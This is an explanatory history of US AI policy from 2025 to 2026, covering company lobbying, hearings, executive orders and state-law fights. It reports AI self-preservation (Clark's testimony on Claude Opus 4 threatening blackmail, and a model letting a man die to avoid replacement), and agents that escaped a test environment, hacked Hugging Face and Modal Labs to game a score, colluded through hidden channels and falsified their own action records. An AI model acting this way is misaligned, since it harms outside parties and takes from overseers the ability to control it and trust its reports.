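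In a passage about the companies, Vance said that the people who demand regulation most aggressively are often those who already lead the market. He argued that when "a massive incumbent" asks for safety rules, governments should ask whether the rules would benefit the public or the incumbent. From the New World's *Take JD Vance's AI Speech Literally* likens such requests to the strategy of Sam Bankman-Fried, who lobbied for cryptocurrency regulation before his exchange, FTX, collapsed.

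Vance's question is fair, and it is the starting point of capture theory. But he gave no way of answering it, and his description of the incumbents was out of date by February 2025. Google, Meta and OpenAI had all opposed California's SB 1047 the year before. The administration did not keep its distance from large companies either. The day after the repeal, Sam Altman stood beside Trump at the White House to announce Stargate, a $500 billion plan for data centres. Vance's question also applies to incumbents that ask to be spared regulation, as two did in March 2025.

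### What three companies asked for in March 2025

The White House invited public comment to prepare its plan. In *American AI companies have very different ideas about regulation*, Meyer (2025) compared the main developers' answers and noted that OpenAI, which had loudly called for AI legislation a year or two earlier, now wanted Congress to legislate only to override the states. Meta did not publicise its proposals.

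In OpenAI's letter, its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane (2025), proposed that companies work with the Commerce Department on a "purely voluntary and optional basis". The government could test their models and would share classified intelligence about threats. Companies that took part would get an easier route to federal contracts, protection from liability and, above all, exemption from state rules on the security of frontier models. Lehane gave SB 1047 as the example of such rules. He argued that states had already introduced 781 AI bills that year, and that American companies would have to obey the resulting laws while Chinese companies could more easily escape them.

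This bargain was very good for OpenAI. Meyer pointed out that the leading developers had already volunteered for government testing under Biden, so OpenAI was offering something it already did in exchange for blocking state laws. A company could also leave a voluntary scheme whenever a test went badly, and the state laws would stay blocked.

Google also wanted Congress to override state laws on frontier models. In its *Response to the National Science Foundation’s and Office of Science & Technology* (2025), it complained that policymakers had paid "disproportionate attention to the risks" and too little to the harm done by misguided rules. It would accept federal regulation of particular uses of AI, such as medicine, where existing law fell short. In a blog post summarizing the submission, Google borrowed Vance's phrase about catching "lightning in a bottle", and OpenAI also quoted him in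 its letter.

Anthropic (2025) also flattered the administration by praising its energy policy, but asked for more from government. It expected "powerful AI", with the intellect of a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, as soon as late 2026 or 2027. It reported worrying improvements in the ability of its newest model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to support parts of biological weapons work. DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese model that anyone could download, had answered most of Anthropic's questions about making such weapons, even when the malicious purpose was plain. Anthropic concluded that officials first needed the means to collect evidence on national security risks, and that if the evidence showed critical risks, the law should require developers to test for them. It asked Trump to preserve the US AI Safety Institute.

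| | OpenAI | Google | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal duties on developers | None; a voluntary partnership | Rules for particular uses, where existing law falls short | Compulsory tests if evidence shows critical risks |
| Government testing | Of models whose makers volunteer | Shared protocols for national security risks | The capacity to assess any powerful model, American or foreign |
| Biden's limits on chip exports | Let more countries buy without a cap | Too heavy a burden on American cloud companies | Tighten them, and stop sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China |

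Self-interest explains much of the table. Google rents out computing abroad and would have lost sales under Biden's export limits, while Anthropic sells no chips and competes with Chinese developers who need them. Anthropic's request for compulsory tests is harder to explain by self-interest, though the company already ran such tests and would have had little to change. In the same letter, Anthropic asked for 50 gigawatts of new power for the AI industry by 2027, so it was not asking for a slowdown.

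### Altman's second Senate hearing

On 8 May 2025 Altman testified to the Senate Commerce Committee, whose chairman, the Texas Republican Ted Cruz, opposed almost any regulation of AI. Cruz asked how harmful it would be to follow Europe and create "a heavy-handed prior approval government regulatory process". Altman answered, "I think that would be disastrous". Lima-Strong's *Transcript* (2025) records the exchange.

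Cruz had asked a loaded question, and Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, objected that nobody on his side was proposing European-style approval. But Altman had proposed something close to that in 2023, when he asked the Senate for a licensing agency. Brad Smith of Microsoft had also changed position. He had supported the Blumenthal-Hawley outline for licensing in September 2023, but now warned that approval requirements "would really slow innovation".

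Altman argued that an AI company needs computing power, algorithms and data, and falls behind if rules restrict any of them. He also argued that American influence depends on people abroad choosing American products, and that they will choose others if regulation holds American ones back. He later described an in-joke at OpenAI about announcing a great new feature and then adding that it is "not available in the EU", because models go through a long process before they can be released there.

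Only the last of these reasons, the delay in Europe, bears directly on approval before release. A country could license models without changing its rules on training data or the supply of chips. The delay is a drawback, but in 2023 Altman must have foreseen some delay, since any test that a model has to pass takes time.

Schatz then asked whether self-regulation was enough. Altman said no, "some policy is good", but that as he had learned more about how the world works, he had become more afraid of policy going too far. This was the closest he came to explaining the change. He then said that people who board a plane want to trust that it is safe without testing it themselves. They can do so largely because the Federal Aviation Administration must certify a new type of airliner before it carries passengers, which is the kind of prior approval Altman had just called disastrous.

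Altman still supported outside testing, which he called a critical part of OpenAI's process, as long as companies did it voluntarily. When the witnesses were asked whether NIST should set standards for AI, the other three said yes and Altman said, "I don't think we need it. It can be helpful."

His expectations about the technology had moved the other way. In 2023 he had wanted licences because of what models might become on the way to artificial general intelligence. In his written statement, *Testimony of Sam Altman* (Altman, 2025), he was confident that AI would reach that point during Trump's term, which made his earlier reason for licensing more pressing. He wrote that such a system must be safe but asked for no regulator or licence. Zvi Mowshowitz, a commentator on AI, guessed in *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing* (thezvi) that Altman was representing his business and fitting in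 with the mood. Altman may also have sincerely changed his mind about what regulators can do. But he did not tell the senators that the danger had shrunk, which would have been the most direct reason for withdrawing his request.

### The ten-year ban on state laws

At the end of the hearing, Cruz asked the witnesses whether they would support a ten-year "learning period" on comprehensive AI regulation by the states. Altman was not sure what that meant but said a single, light federal approach "sounds great to me". Within days, House Republicans wrote a ten-year ban into Trump's main tax and spending bill, the One Big Beautiful Bill. The ban would have stopped states from enforcing laws that regulated AI models or automated decisions, but not general laws that treated AI like anything else. The House passed the bill on 22 May by a single vote.

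Amodei opposed the ban in *The New York Times* on 5 June. He called it too blunt and argued that ten years was far too long for a technology that might change the world in two. He also objected that Congress would restrict the states while putting no national policy in place. He proposed a federal law requiring frontier developers to publish how they test for serious risks and what they do about them. This was less than he had sought from the Senate in 2023, when he wanted tests that a model would have to pass. Still, no other head of a leading developer opposed the ban so publicly.

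Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder and its policy chief, testified on 25 June to a House committee on competition with China. He said America could win the race to build powerful AI, but that winning was not enough and "we have to get safety right". He described an experiment in which Claude Opus 4, working as an assistant at a fictional company, read emails suggesting that an executive would soon replace it and was having an affair. In some runs, the model threatened to reveal the affair. Clark stressed that Anthropic had contrived an extreme situation, and that models from every major laboratory behaved similarly when tested.

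Raja Krishnamoorthi, the committee's senior Democrat, had already played a clip from *The Matrix* and announced a bill to keep artificial general intelligence in line with human values. He now asked about a newer test in which an AI could let a man die to avoid being replaced by another model, and did so. Clark confirmed the description after explaining that researchers study such "edge-case scenarios" so that they can publish what they find. Clark's requests in the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025) were much milder than his examples. He wanted stricter limits on chip sales to China, more money for federal testing and faster use of AI by government agencies. The testing would go through CAISI, the renamed AI Safety Institute that Anthropic had asked Trump to preserve.

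Another witness, Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, summarized both sides of the argument over the ban for the committee. He said thousands of state bills would slow American companies down, but the public wanted protection, so ideally Congress would pass federal rules and override the states at the same time. The ban provided for overriding the states but not for federal rules.

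In the Senate, Cruz rewrote the ban so that states which regulated AI would lose federal money for broadband. He then agreed on a five-year version with Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican who wanted to protect children and her state's musicians, but she withdrew. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. Opposition was weaker than that count suggests, because Cruz voted for removal once he had lost. Still, the Republicans controlled both houses and could not find the votes for a policy that OpenAI, Google and the White House had all wanted in some form.

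After an attempt to attach a similar measure to the annual defence bill failed, Trump signed an executive order on 11 December. He told the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and the Commerce Department to list the most burdensome laws within 90 days. States with laws on the list risked losing some broadband money. Trump also asked his advisers to draft a federal law that would override state AI laws, with exceptions for matters such as child safety.

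An order of this kind cannot cancel a state law; that takes a court or Congress. Lehane had conceded this in a footnote to his March letter. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act eight days after the order, and Illinois went further the following July.

### The AI Action Plan

The White House published its plan, *Winning the Race*, on 23 July 2025. It recommended cutting regulation, building data centres and power plants faster, and steering federal AI money away from states with burdensome rules. But it was less hostile to safety work than Vance's speech might have suggested. CAISI was to examine frontier models for national security risks, including cyberattacks and biological weapons. The plan also recommended research into how models work and how to control them, and checks on customers who order synthetic DNA.

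Anthropic got much of the testing capacity it had asked for and publicly praised the plan, but it did not get a legal requirement for any developer to submit a model for testing. The administration restricted sales of the H20 chip to China in April, as Anthropic wanted, but agreed in July to let them resume. The plan adopted something close to the voluntary partnership OpenAI had proposed, although only Congress could provide the exemption from state law that was supposed to come with it.

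### The dispute between Clark and Sacks

On 13 October 2025 Clark published an essay, "Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear". He compared people today to a child who sees shapes in a dark bedroom. The child turns on the light and finds only clothes on a chair, but people who look closely at modern AI find something real that they do not fully understand. Clark thought too many people were pretending otherwise. He wanted them to admit the danger first, so that they could then "tame it and live together", as quoted in Axios' *New AI battle*.

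David Sacks, a venture capitalist and Trump's AI adviser, replied on social media the next day that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also said the company was mainly responsible for a frenzy of state regulation that was hurting start-ups.

Amodei answered a week later in a statement published by Anthropic. He opened by agreeing with Vance, who had recently said that AI would probably both help and hurt people. He listed the ways Anthropic worked with the administration, including a two-year, $200 million agreement with the Defense Department. He wrote that he had disagreed with "a single proposed amendment" to Trump's bill, and that Anthropic had backed SB 53 only because Congress was too slow. The statement never mentions Clark's essay or repeats its argument.

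Several of these claims can be checked.

- **Anthropic caused the rush of state laws.** This is wrong, or at least nothing supports it. OpenAI had counted 781 state bills by March, six months before Anthropic endorsed SB 53. The only other major safety bill on which it had taken a prominent position was SB 1047, where it asked legislators to weaken the text.
- **The laws Anthropic backed hurt start-ups.** SB 53 is poor evidence for this, since it exempts smaller companies from its main duty. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had proposed an early version of that exemption.
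- **SB 53 applies only to the very largest companies.** Amodei overstated this, because smaller frontier developers still have some reporting duties. In practice very few start-ups could afford to train a frontier model.
- **The Senate rejected the state-law ban by 99 to 1.** Amodei had the count right, although the ban was part of the House bill and the amendment was the proposal to remove it. He was also right that it came with no federal alternative.

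Sacks accused Anthropic of a capture strategy, which is a claim about motive, but his post offered no evidence for it. He could have pointed out that Anthropic helped write the terms of its own regulation, which is what capture theory warns about. But a company trying to shut out small rivals would be unlikely to propose exempting them. Clark had also expressed much the same fear to a Republican-led committee in June, with little prospect of getting a strict law out of it, so it is hard to see the fear as a performance for regulators.

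Axios challenged both sides. It pointed out that Sacks and several colleagues came from the ranks of wealthy technology investors, who have their own reasons to dislike regulation, and that Anthropic was raising and spending billions to build technology it called frightening. Neither point settles who was right about state laws, but the second is more serious because Amodei boasted in his statement that Anthropic's annualized revenue had grown from $1 billion to $7 billion in nine months.

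In December Amodei went to Washington to meet administration officials and senators and repair relations. Trump signed the order against state laws the same month.

### "The Adolescence of Technology" and the Pentagon

In January 2026 Amodei published a long essay, "The Adolescence of Technology", returning to the subject his October statement had avoided. He described five dangers: AI systems that act against their makers' wishes, individuals who use AI to kill on a large scale, governments or companies that use it to seize power, mass unemployment, and unforeseen side effects. He complained that politicians had shifted their focus from AI's risks to its opportunities, although the world was "considerably closer to real danger in 2026 than we were in 2023".

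Amodei still wanted to begin with transparency laws like California's and add stricter rules only if evidence of particular dangers emerged. He again put great weight on keeping advanced chips from China. Readers who accepted his account of the danger might find these proposals too weak. He held back partly for political reasons, since he thought heavy rules had no chance without clearer evidence.

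He also argued that democracies should use AI to defend themselves without becoming more like their enemies. He ruled out mass surveillance and propaganda aimed at their own citizens, and urged great caution over fully autonomous weapons. Within weeks, these limits became a practical issue for Anthropic, whose terms barred the Defense Department (which now calls itself the Department of War) from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that fire without human control. The department insisted on the right to use the model for any lawful purpose.

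Officials said they had no plans for either use, and argued that a supplier should not decide what the armed forces may lawfully do. That principle is reasonable, because voters can remove a government but not a chief executive. Anthropic replied that current models were too unreliable for autonomous weapons, and that surveillance law had not kept up with what AI could do with data that anyone can buy. The department could have ended the contract and found another supplier. Instead, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic a deadline and threatened to compel it under the Defense Production Act, the law behind Biden's reporting rules.

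Amodei refused. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth declared the company a risk to the military supply chain, a label meant for suppliers that a foreign adversary might exploit. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department that night and said it contained similar limits.

The contract was worth at most $100 million a year to Anthropic, about 1.4 per cent of the revenue rate Amodei reported in October. Far more revenue was at risk from the label, because military contractors might have had to drop Claude too. Anthropic sued on 9 March. On 26 March Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, suspended the measures while the case continued, finding that the government had probably punished the company for criticising it in public. A second case, over a separate legal basis for the label, was still before an appeals court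 in Washington.

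## Calls for binding tests and a slower pace, April to August 2026

### Mythos and the April meeting

On 7 April 2026, while still suing the government, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that the government wanted to use. The model could find and exploit security flaws, including some that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A bank could use such a model to repair its own software, but a thief with the same model might find the flaws first, so it mattered a great deal who got access and when.

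Mythos also gave officials evidence they could check, because an engineer can confirm that a flaw exists and that an attack on it works. Earlier warnings were based on forecasts, which officials had to take on trust.

On 17 April Dario Amodei met Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Arab News' *White House and Anthropic CEO discuss working together* reported that the White House called the talks "productive and constructive" and promised similar talks with other developers. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic, Trump Officials Meet to Discuss Mythos Access* (2026) reported that the administration wanted wider access to Mythos, so it needed Anthropic as a supplier while opposing the company in court.

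Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* reports that in early 2025 Trump's officials commonly thought AI's abilities were greatly exaggerated. By May 2026 some of them were publicly describing a planned oversight scheme as an "FDA for AI", after the agency that approves drugs, according to Tech Policy Press.

### Trump's order of 2 June

Trump was due to sign an executive order on frontier AI on 21 May, and several companies planned to send executives to the signing. He called it off, telling reporters that America was ahead of China and that he did not want to "get in the way of that lead" (PBS). He reportedly changed his mind after calls from David Sacks, his former AI adviser, and other technology leaders (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). He signed a narrower version on 2 June without a ceremony. The May draft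 had already ruled out a licensing scheme, so the calls did not block one.

The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* requires the National Security Agency (NSA) to use a classified process to measure how good AI models are at hacking. The agency's director then decides which ones count as "covered frontier models". A developer may ask whether its model qualifies, give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it, and help to choose those partners. Officials had until 1 August to design this framework (Rubin, Gass and colleagues, 2026). The order also created a clearinghouse, led by the Treasury, to coordinate the repair of software flaws.

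The order imposes duties only on federal agencies. Developers can decline to take part, and those that take part don't have to reach a pass mark. The NSA's process covers only hacking, so a model that was poor at hacking but very good at designing pathogens would not be covered. California Insider reported that Senator Bernie Sanders called it "good news" that Trump had acknowledged a real threat, but said the order "does almost nothing to protect Americans".

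### "Policy on the AI Exponential"

On 10 June, Amodei published his essay "Policy on the AI Exponential", and Anthropic published its Advanced AI Framework, a proposal for legislators. Amodei welcomed Trump's order as an incremental step but thought the risks now justified "more serious and binding regulation". He proposed regulating frontier models much as the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft. The models would have to be tested and audited, and the government could block or reverse the release of any that fell short.

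Anthropic's proposal would cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. By Epoch AI's May count, about 18 models would exceed this compute threshold, compared with three for California's threshold of 10^26 operations. The spending test would also cover a well-funded laboratory with no products on sale, which California's revenue test exempts from the main duties of the state's law.

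The process would run roughly as follows:

1. The developer tests its models for four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and automated AI research. It publishes the results when it releases a significantly more capable model, and a report on its overall risk at least every six months.
2. An independent evaluator examines the models and safeguards, and publishes a review of the risk report.
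3. A government agency looks for one of four failings: missing documents, an unqualified or conflicted evaluator, an evaluator who had too little time or access, or a finding by the developer or evaluator that the models pose a significant risk of catastrophe despite their safeguards.
4. If it finds one, it can seek a fine, a ban on further releases until the developer fixes the problem or, in extreme cases, limits on a model already in use.

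Anthropic's framework would require evaluators to be engaged "regularly", but it does not make each release wait for their review, so a developer could apparently start selling a model before any outsider had examined it. This is weaker than the aviation comparison suggests, since an airliner needs its certificate before it carries passengers.

Several of the optional safeguards address political favouritism. They would confine the agency to the listed failings, make it hold equally capable models to the same standard, and let a developer seek a fast judicial review. After the Pentagon dispute Anthropic had an obvious interest in such limits, but they would protect its competitors equally. The limits would also leave the agency no ground to act if government scientists spotted a danger that both the company and its evaluator had missed.

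### Whether Amodei could have asked sooner

Amodei says he had asked only for disclosure until then because nobody knew what form the risks would take, and early rules might have missed them. He also says most policymakers saw AI as something like the latest consumer app, so disclosure and similar measures "felt like all that was possible".

Amodei had already asked for binding tests in July 2023, when he told the Senate that new models should have to pass "a rigorous battery of safety tests" before release. He compared them to cars and aircraft, as he did again in 2026. He stopped asking for binding tests between the two requests, and the 2026 essay doesn't mention the first one. He also reversed his advice on timing. In 2023 he wanted senators to legislate ahead of the technology, but in 2026 he wanted policies for "the dangers that are emerging today".

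Uncertainty about the risks is also a poor explanation for the gap. Mythos was evidence about hacking, and Amodei wrote only that biological risks "may soon follow", yet he asked for compulsory tests of both. If evidence about one danger justified testing for the others in 2026, not knowing their exact form cannot have been a decisive objection to testing in 2025. By May 2025, Anthropic had already tightened the safeguards on one of its models because of the risk of biological weapons.

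The political reason is stronger. Licensing never came to a vote in the Senate, and in 2025 Congress was debating whether to stop the states from regulating AI. A company that kept demanding binding tests would probably have gained nothing and lost access to officials. That explains why Anthropic lobbied for weaker laws, but Amodei could still have said in public that they were too weak.

### The government blocks Anthropic's models

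The day the essay came out, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* noted that its ideas went far beyond anything Washington was seriously considering, and predicted that critics would call them a marketing ploy or a way to lock in Anthropic's dominance. Sacks had already accused the company of "fear-mongering" the previous October. That charge is hard to sustain on hacking, at least, because officials with no interest in Anthropic's sales took the danger seriously. At the end of June the CIA director, John Ratcliffe, compared the most advanced models to nuclear weapons. Anthropic could still benefit commercially from warnings that were true.

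On 12 June, two days after the essay, a government directive barred foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from the company's newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The Commerce Department relied on its power over exports rather than a new law, Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone to be sure of complying.

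Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards, but said that this had exposed only minor, known flaws that rival models could also find. It argued that applying the same standard to all developers would halt almost all new releases. Anthropic repeated that government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a "statutory process" that was transparent, fair and grounded in technical facts.

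Anthropic favoured a power to block but opposed the directive. It had set out its conditions for such a power two days earlier, and said the directive met none of them. The harder problem is that secrecy is sometimes justified. Officials who know of a serious weakness in a model cannot always publish it, and a court case might take longer than an attacker needs to exploit it.

The department lifted the controls on 30 June. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for and fix security risks, work with the government on protocols for future models and report malicious activity (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). He kept the right to reimpose the restrictions. Also in June, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request. Sam Altman said this was not "quite the process that we think is optimal".

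OpenAI received a request and Anthropic an order, which suggests that officials were not simply punishing Anthropic. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, called the result a "de facto frontier AI licensing scheme". Trump's order had disclaimed any authority for licensing ten days before the directive, but that clause applies only to the order's section on frontier models and does not limit older powers over exports. Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) described a "shadow AI policy" of case-by-case interventions without clear rules. Such a policy may be worse for developers than a statute, because they cannot know in advance what standard a model has to meet.

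### Congress, rivals and the states

OpenAI's rival proposal had come out on 2 June, the same day as Trump's order. It did not give its evaluator the power to stop a release. In Congress, Senator Mark Warner's bill would make federal testing compulsory, but it was almost as mild. According to King & Spalding, the NSA's director would only share guidance with developers after a test, and developers could ignore it.

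On 4 June Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the House draft with the three-year override of state AI laws. FGS Global (2026) judged it the most significant bipartisan attempt so far at a federal framework. Trump was also urging Congress to override state rules, according to The American Bazaar (2026). Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reported that Sacks had left the White House by then, but that Ryan Baasch of the National Economic Council continued Sacks's campaign for preemption. Pillsbury (2026) noted that the Justice Department had meanwhile joined a lawsuit by Elon Musk's xAI against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination.

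Anthropic's framework would let Congress override state laws only on matters that a rigorous federal law covered, such as testing for catastrophic risk. Following the federal rules would not protect a company from state lawsuits. In March 2025, OpenAI had asked for almost the reverse, a voluntary federal scheme with protection from liability and from state rules on frontier models.

### The attack on Hugging Face

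OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its AI agents had attacked Hugging Face. After escaping from their test environment, the agents had also broken into a second company, Modal Labs. Nobody had told them to do this; they were trying to raise their score on a test of hacking skill. Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion days before OpenAI linked the attack to its own testing, according to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026).

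OpenAI gave three outside investigators, two from the evaluation group METR and one from Redwood Research, access for a total of six days. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart had set up a way to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. A fault in the test had made many agents' tasks impossible, so those agents looked for a way to fool the scoring system. The investigators think the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked, rather than to steal the answers. Some agents recognised that the attack was outside their assignment and took part anyway. Some also falsified parts of the record of their own actions, but only on a small scale.

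The investigators had unusually good evidence, including more than a thousand transcripts of the agents' private reasoning, but they relied on AI tools, which they describe as often unreliable, to read most of it. They took no payment, but used about $400,000 worth of OpenAI's models for free. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, but the investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where the report notes it. They also admit that fear of discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future affected some of their judgment calls in drafting and editing. Inspectors who need a company's permission will always face that pressure, which is a good reason to make access compulsory.

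Until July, the debate had mostly concerned what people might do with a model after its release. The July attack on Hugging Face began inside OpenAI, with no human attacker or customer involved. One of the two models that took part was a version of GPT-5.6, and officials had spent June controlling who could use GPT-5.6. The other was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, so a power to block releases would not have stopped it.

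Much of the draft legislation had the same gap. The text of the FRONTIER Act that Trahan's office published is dated the day after OpenAI's disclosure. It defines deploying a model as making it available to a third party (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), so a rule that applies on deployment would not cover a company's own tests. Anthropic's framework calls for developers to report on the risks of internal use but, like California's SB 53, counts a loss of control as a critical incident only if it kills or injures someone.

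Disclosure rules also looked weaker, because OpenAI could not have promptly reported an attack it had not noticed. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) concluded that laboratories could no longer guarantee that they could contain their agents, and that researchers doubted better security alone would solve the problem. One of the investigators, writing for Planned Obsolescence, called the attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". METR asked for independent investigations of the most serious incidents at every company, according to The Decoder.

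Supporters of open-weight models drew a different lesson. Hugging Face had reportedly defended itself with the help of GLM 5.2, an open Chinese model. On 24 July Jensen Huang of Nvidia argued that open models give defenders more tools, and Meta, Microsoft, Google and OpenAI, but not Anthropic, joined him in signing a letter in support of open models. Three days later Amodei opposed a general ban on open models but asked for compulsory safety tests of powerful ones, as Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) recounts.

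### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 4 June Anthropic became the first frontier developer to call explicitly for a way to pause AI development worldwide. It disclosed that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of its internal code, and warned that AI might soon build its own successors without meaningful human oversight. Amodei then told ABC News that a pause would work only if every important developer, including those in hostile countries, agreed to it and others could verify it. He added, "I don't trust China at all", but said governments "should be willing to at least try" (Leath (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei calls for stronger regulation of AI*).

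The attack on Hugging Face brought OpenAI closer to this position. Altman said it was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and that OpenAI had paused training in response. He began to say that developers might have to pace their work so that society could prepare.

On 28 July, employees of the leading AI companies published a short statement, "Pacing the Frontier". The signatories write that AI could bring about a much better future but may not, and that the leading companies believe they "could be close to automating AI research" (thezvi, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). They add that society "may need the option to buy time" to deal with emerging risks and strengthen oversight (Reece, 2026), but that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. They therefore asked the US government to back work with other countries on the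 technology and institutions that would allow the world "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (Communicate Online, *AI leaders urge US government to prepare safeguards as automation accelerates*).

A first-day copy of the list, saved in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), has 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous.

| Employer | Signatories | Share |
|---|---|---|
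| Anthropic | 533 | 47% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 29% |
| Google | 191 | 17% |
| Meta | 62 | 5% |
| Others | 18 | 2% |

The number of signatories reached 1,324 by 2 August, according to Willison (2026). They included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and the head of AI safety at Google DeepMind. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the statement as companies, and Altman said that OpenAI had helped with the wording. The companies' involvement makes the statement weaker evidence of independent concern among staff, but stronger evidence of what the two companies would accept.

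The signatories accepted very little, since the statement sets no date or limit on capability and does not call for anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause", only the option of one. The new statement makes far smaller demands than the 2023 pause letter, which the heads of the leading developers did not sign, and so it won far more support inside the industry.

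The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) collected several objections to the statement. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, mocked the signatories for asking the government to stop their own work. OpenAI's pause in training shows that a company can stop by itself, at least briefly, but it cannot inspect its competitors, and the statement asks for help with that. Adam Thierer, a policy analyst who opposes most AI regulation, argued that a global body would not restrain China and would leave America more vulnerable. China's Commerce Ministry had accused the United States of "AI hegemonism" the day before the statement appeared, so an early agreement did look unlikely. The newsletter itself made the most telling objection, that founders, chief scientists and a chief executive had the standing to propose a date or a first draft of the criteria for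 slowing down, but offered neither.

Altman said the day after publication that he had discussed the "need" to slow AI development with White House officials. On 4 August Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat in the House, endorsed the statement and called for "clear, mandatory rules of the road", citing attacks by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models (Gottheimer (2026), in *STATEMENT*). A month later the main legislators behind the California, New York and Illinois laws replied in a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026). They agreed that coordinated pacing was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe, but they addressed their appeal to the companies, which had said they needed a government's help to coordinate.

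## The chief executives' joint call and the White House Accord, September 2026

### A resignation at Anthropic

On Tuesday 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic and was leaving the AI industry. He had spent three years working on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from enormous amounts of text, first at OpenAI and then, for the last four months, at Anthropic. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote, adding that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the end of the decade.

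Coxon thought the safety work at both companies was too weak for the pressure it was under, but he did not say it was fake, as Stanciuc (2026) points out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. He argued that researchers could see the hazards but carried on because they believed a competitor would move faster if they stopped. He also thought private companies should not decide alone whether to develop such systems.

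Evan Hubinger, who leads research at Anthropic on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend), replied that Coxon was right. He personally put the chance of AI killing everyone within the next decade above 10 per cent. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", meaning AI far more capable than people. His colleague Samuel Marks wrote that extinction could come in the next few years.

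Hubinger's 10 per cent estimate is a personal judgement that nobody can check. It comes to about 1 per cent a year if spread evenly over ten years. His period runs to 2036, several years past the end of Coxon's, so the two men agreed more about the danger than about its timing. His admission that there was no plan is better evidence than his estimate, because making a plan was his job.

### Why Congress reacted this time

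Within three days, dozens of members of Congress, mostly Democrats and a few Republicans, had called for urgent action, according to *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026). Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, wanted a special session.

Coxon's claim was already familiar. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis had all signed the one-sentence statement about extinction in May 2023. Others had also resigned and spoken out before him, including Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google in 2023, and Daniel Kokotajlo and William Saunders, who had left OpenAI by 2024.

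Some of the difference lay in how Coxon spoke. When senators pressed Altman for his worst fear in 2023, he spoke of "significant harm to the world". Coxon told the public bluntly what his colleagues believed, and people still working at Anthropic confirmed it under their own names. He had also given up his shares in the company, so it was hard to accuse him of advertising its products. His post had 104 million views in about a day, according to Hopkins (2026), *An Anthropic Researcher Quit Over AI Extinction Risk*, although X counts how often a post appears on a screen, not how many people read it.

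The timing probably mattered more. Over the summer, models from several companies had broken into outside systems, so legislators had an example of what the warnings were about, and an election was eight weeks away. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, wrote that legislators had suddenly realised they could gain politically by cracking down on an industry whose data centres were already unpopular.

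Some of the proposals predated the panic. Ted Lieu, the California Democrat who had signed the 2023 statement, was promoting a bill he had introduced with Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican. It would require developers to build a "kill switch" into their systems so that a person could shut the systems down. Moran asked for "deliberate, thoughtful, and prudent policymaking" and said that "we need AI to flourish".

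A kill switch is a modest request, and California's vetoed SB 1047 contained a similar provision. It works only if someone knows when to use it, and Hugging Face had noticed the July attack days before OpenAI traced it to its own agents. A developer also cannot switch off a stolen copy of its model, or one that has spread to computers the developer does not control.

Senator Bernie Sanders said that he and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat in the House, would soon introduce a bill "to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence altogether", which no head of a leading developer had asked for.

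Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator from Arizona, proposed a bipartisan select committee that could study AI as a whole while the permanent committees each handled a part of it. Lieu had privately suggested the same to House Democratic leaders. Hakeem Jeffries, who led the House Democrats, had not decided whether to create one if his party won the majority, and some members feared it would intrude on their own committees' work.

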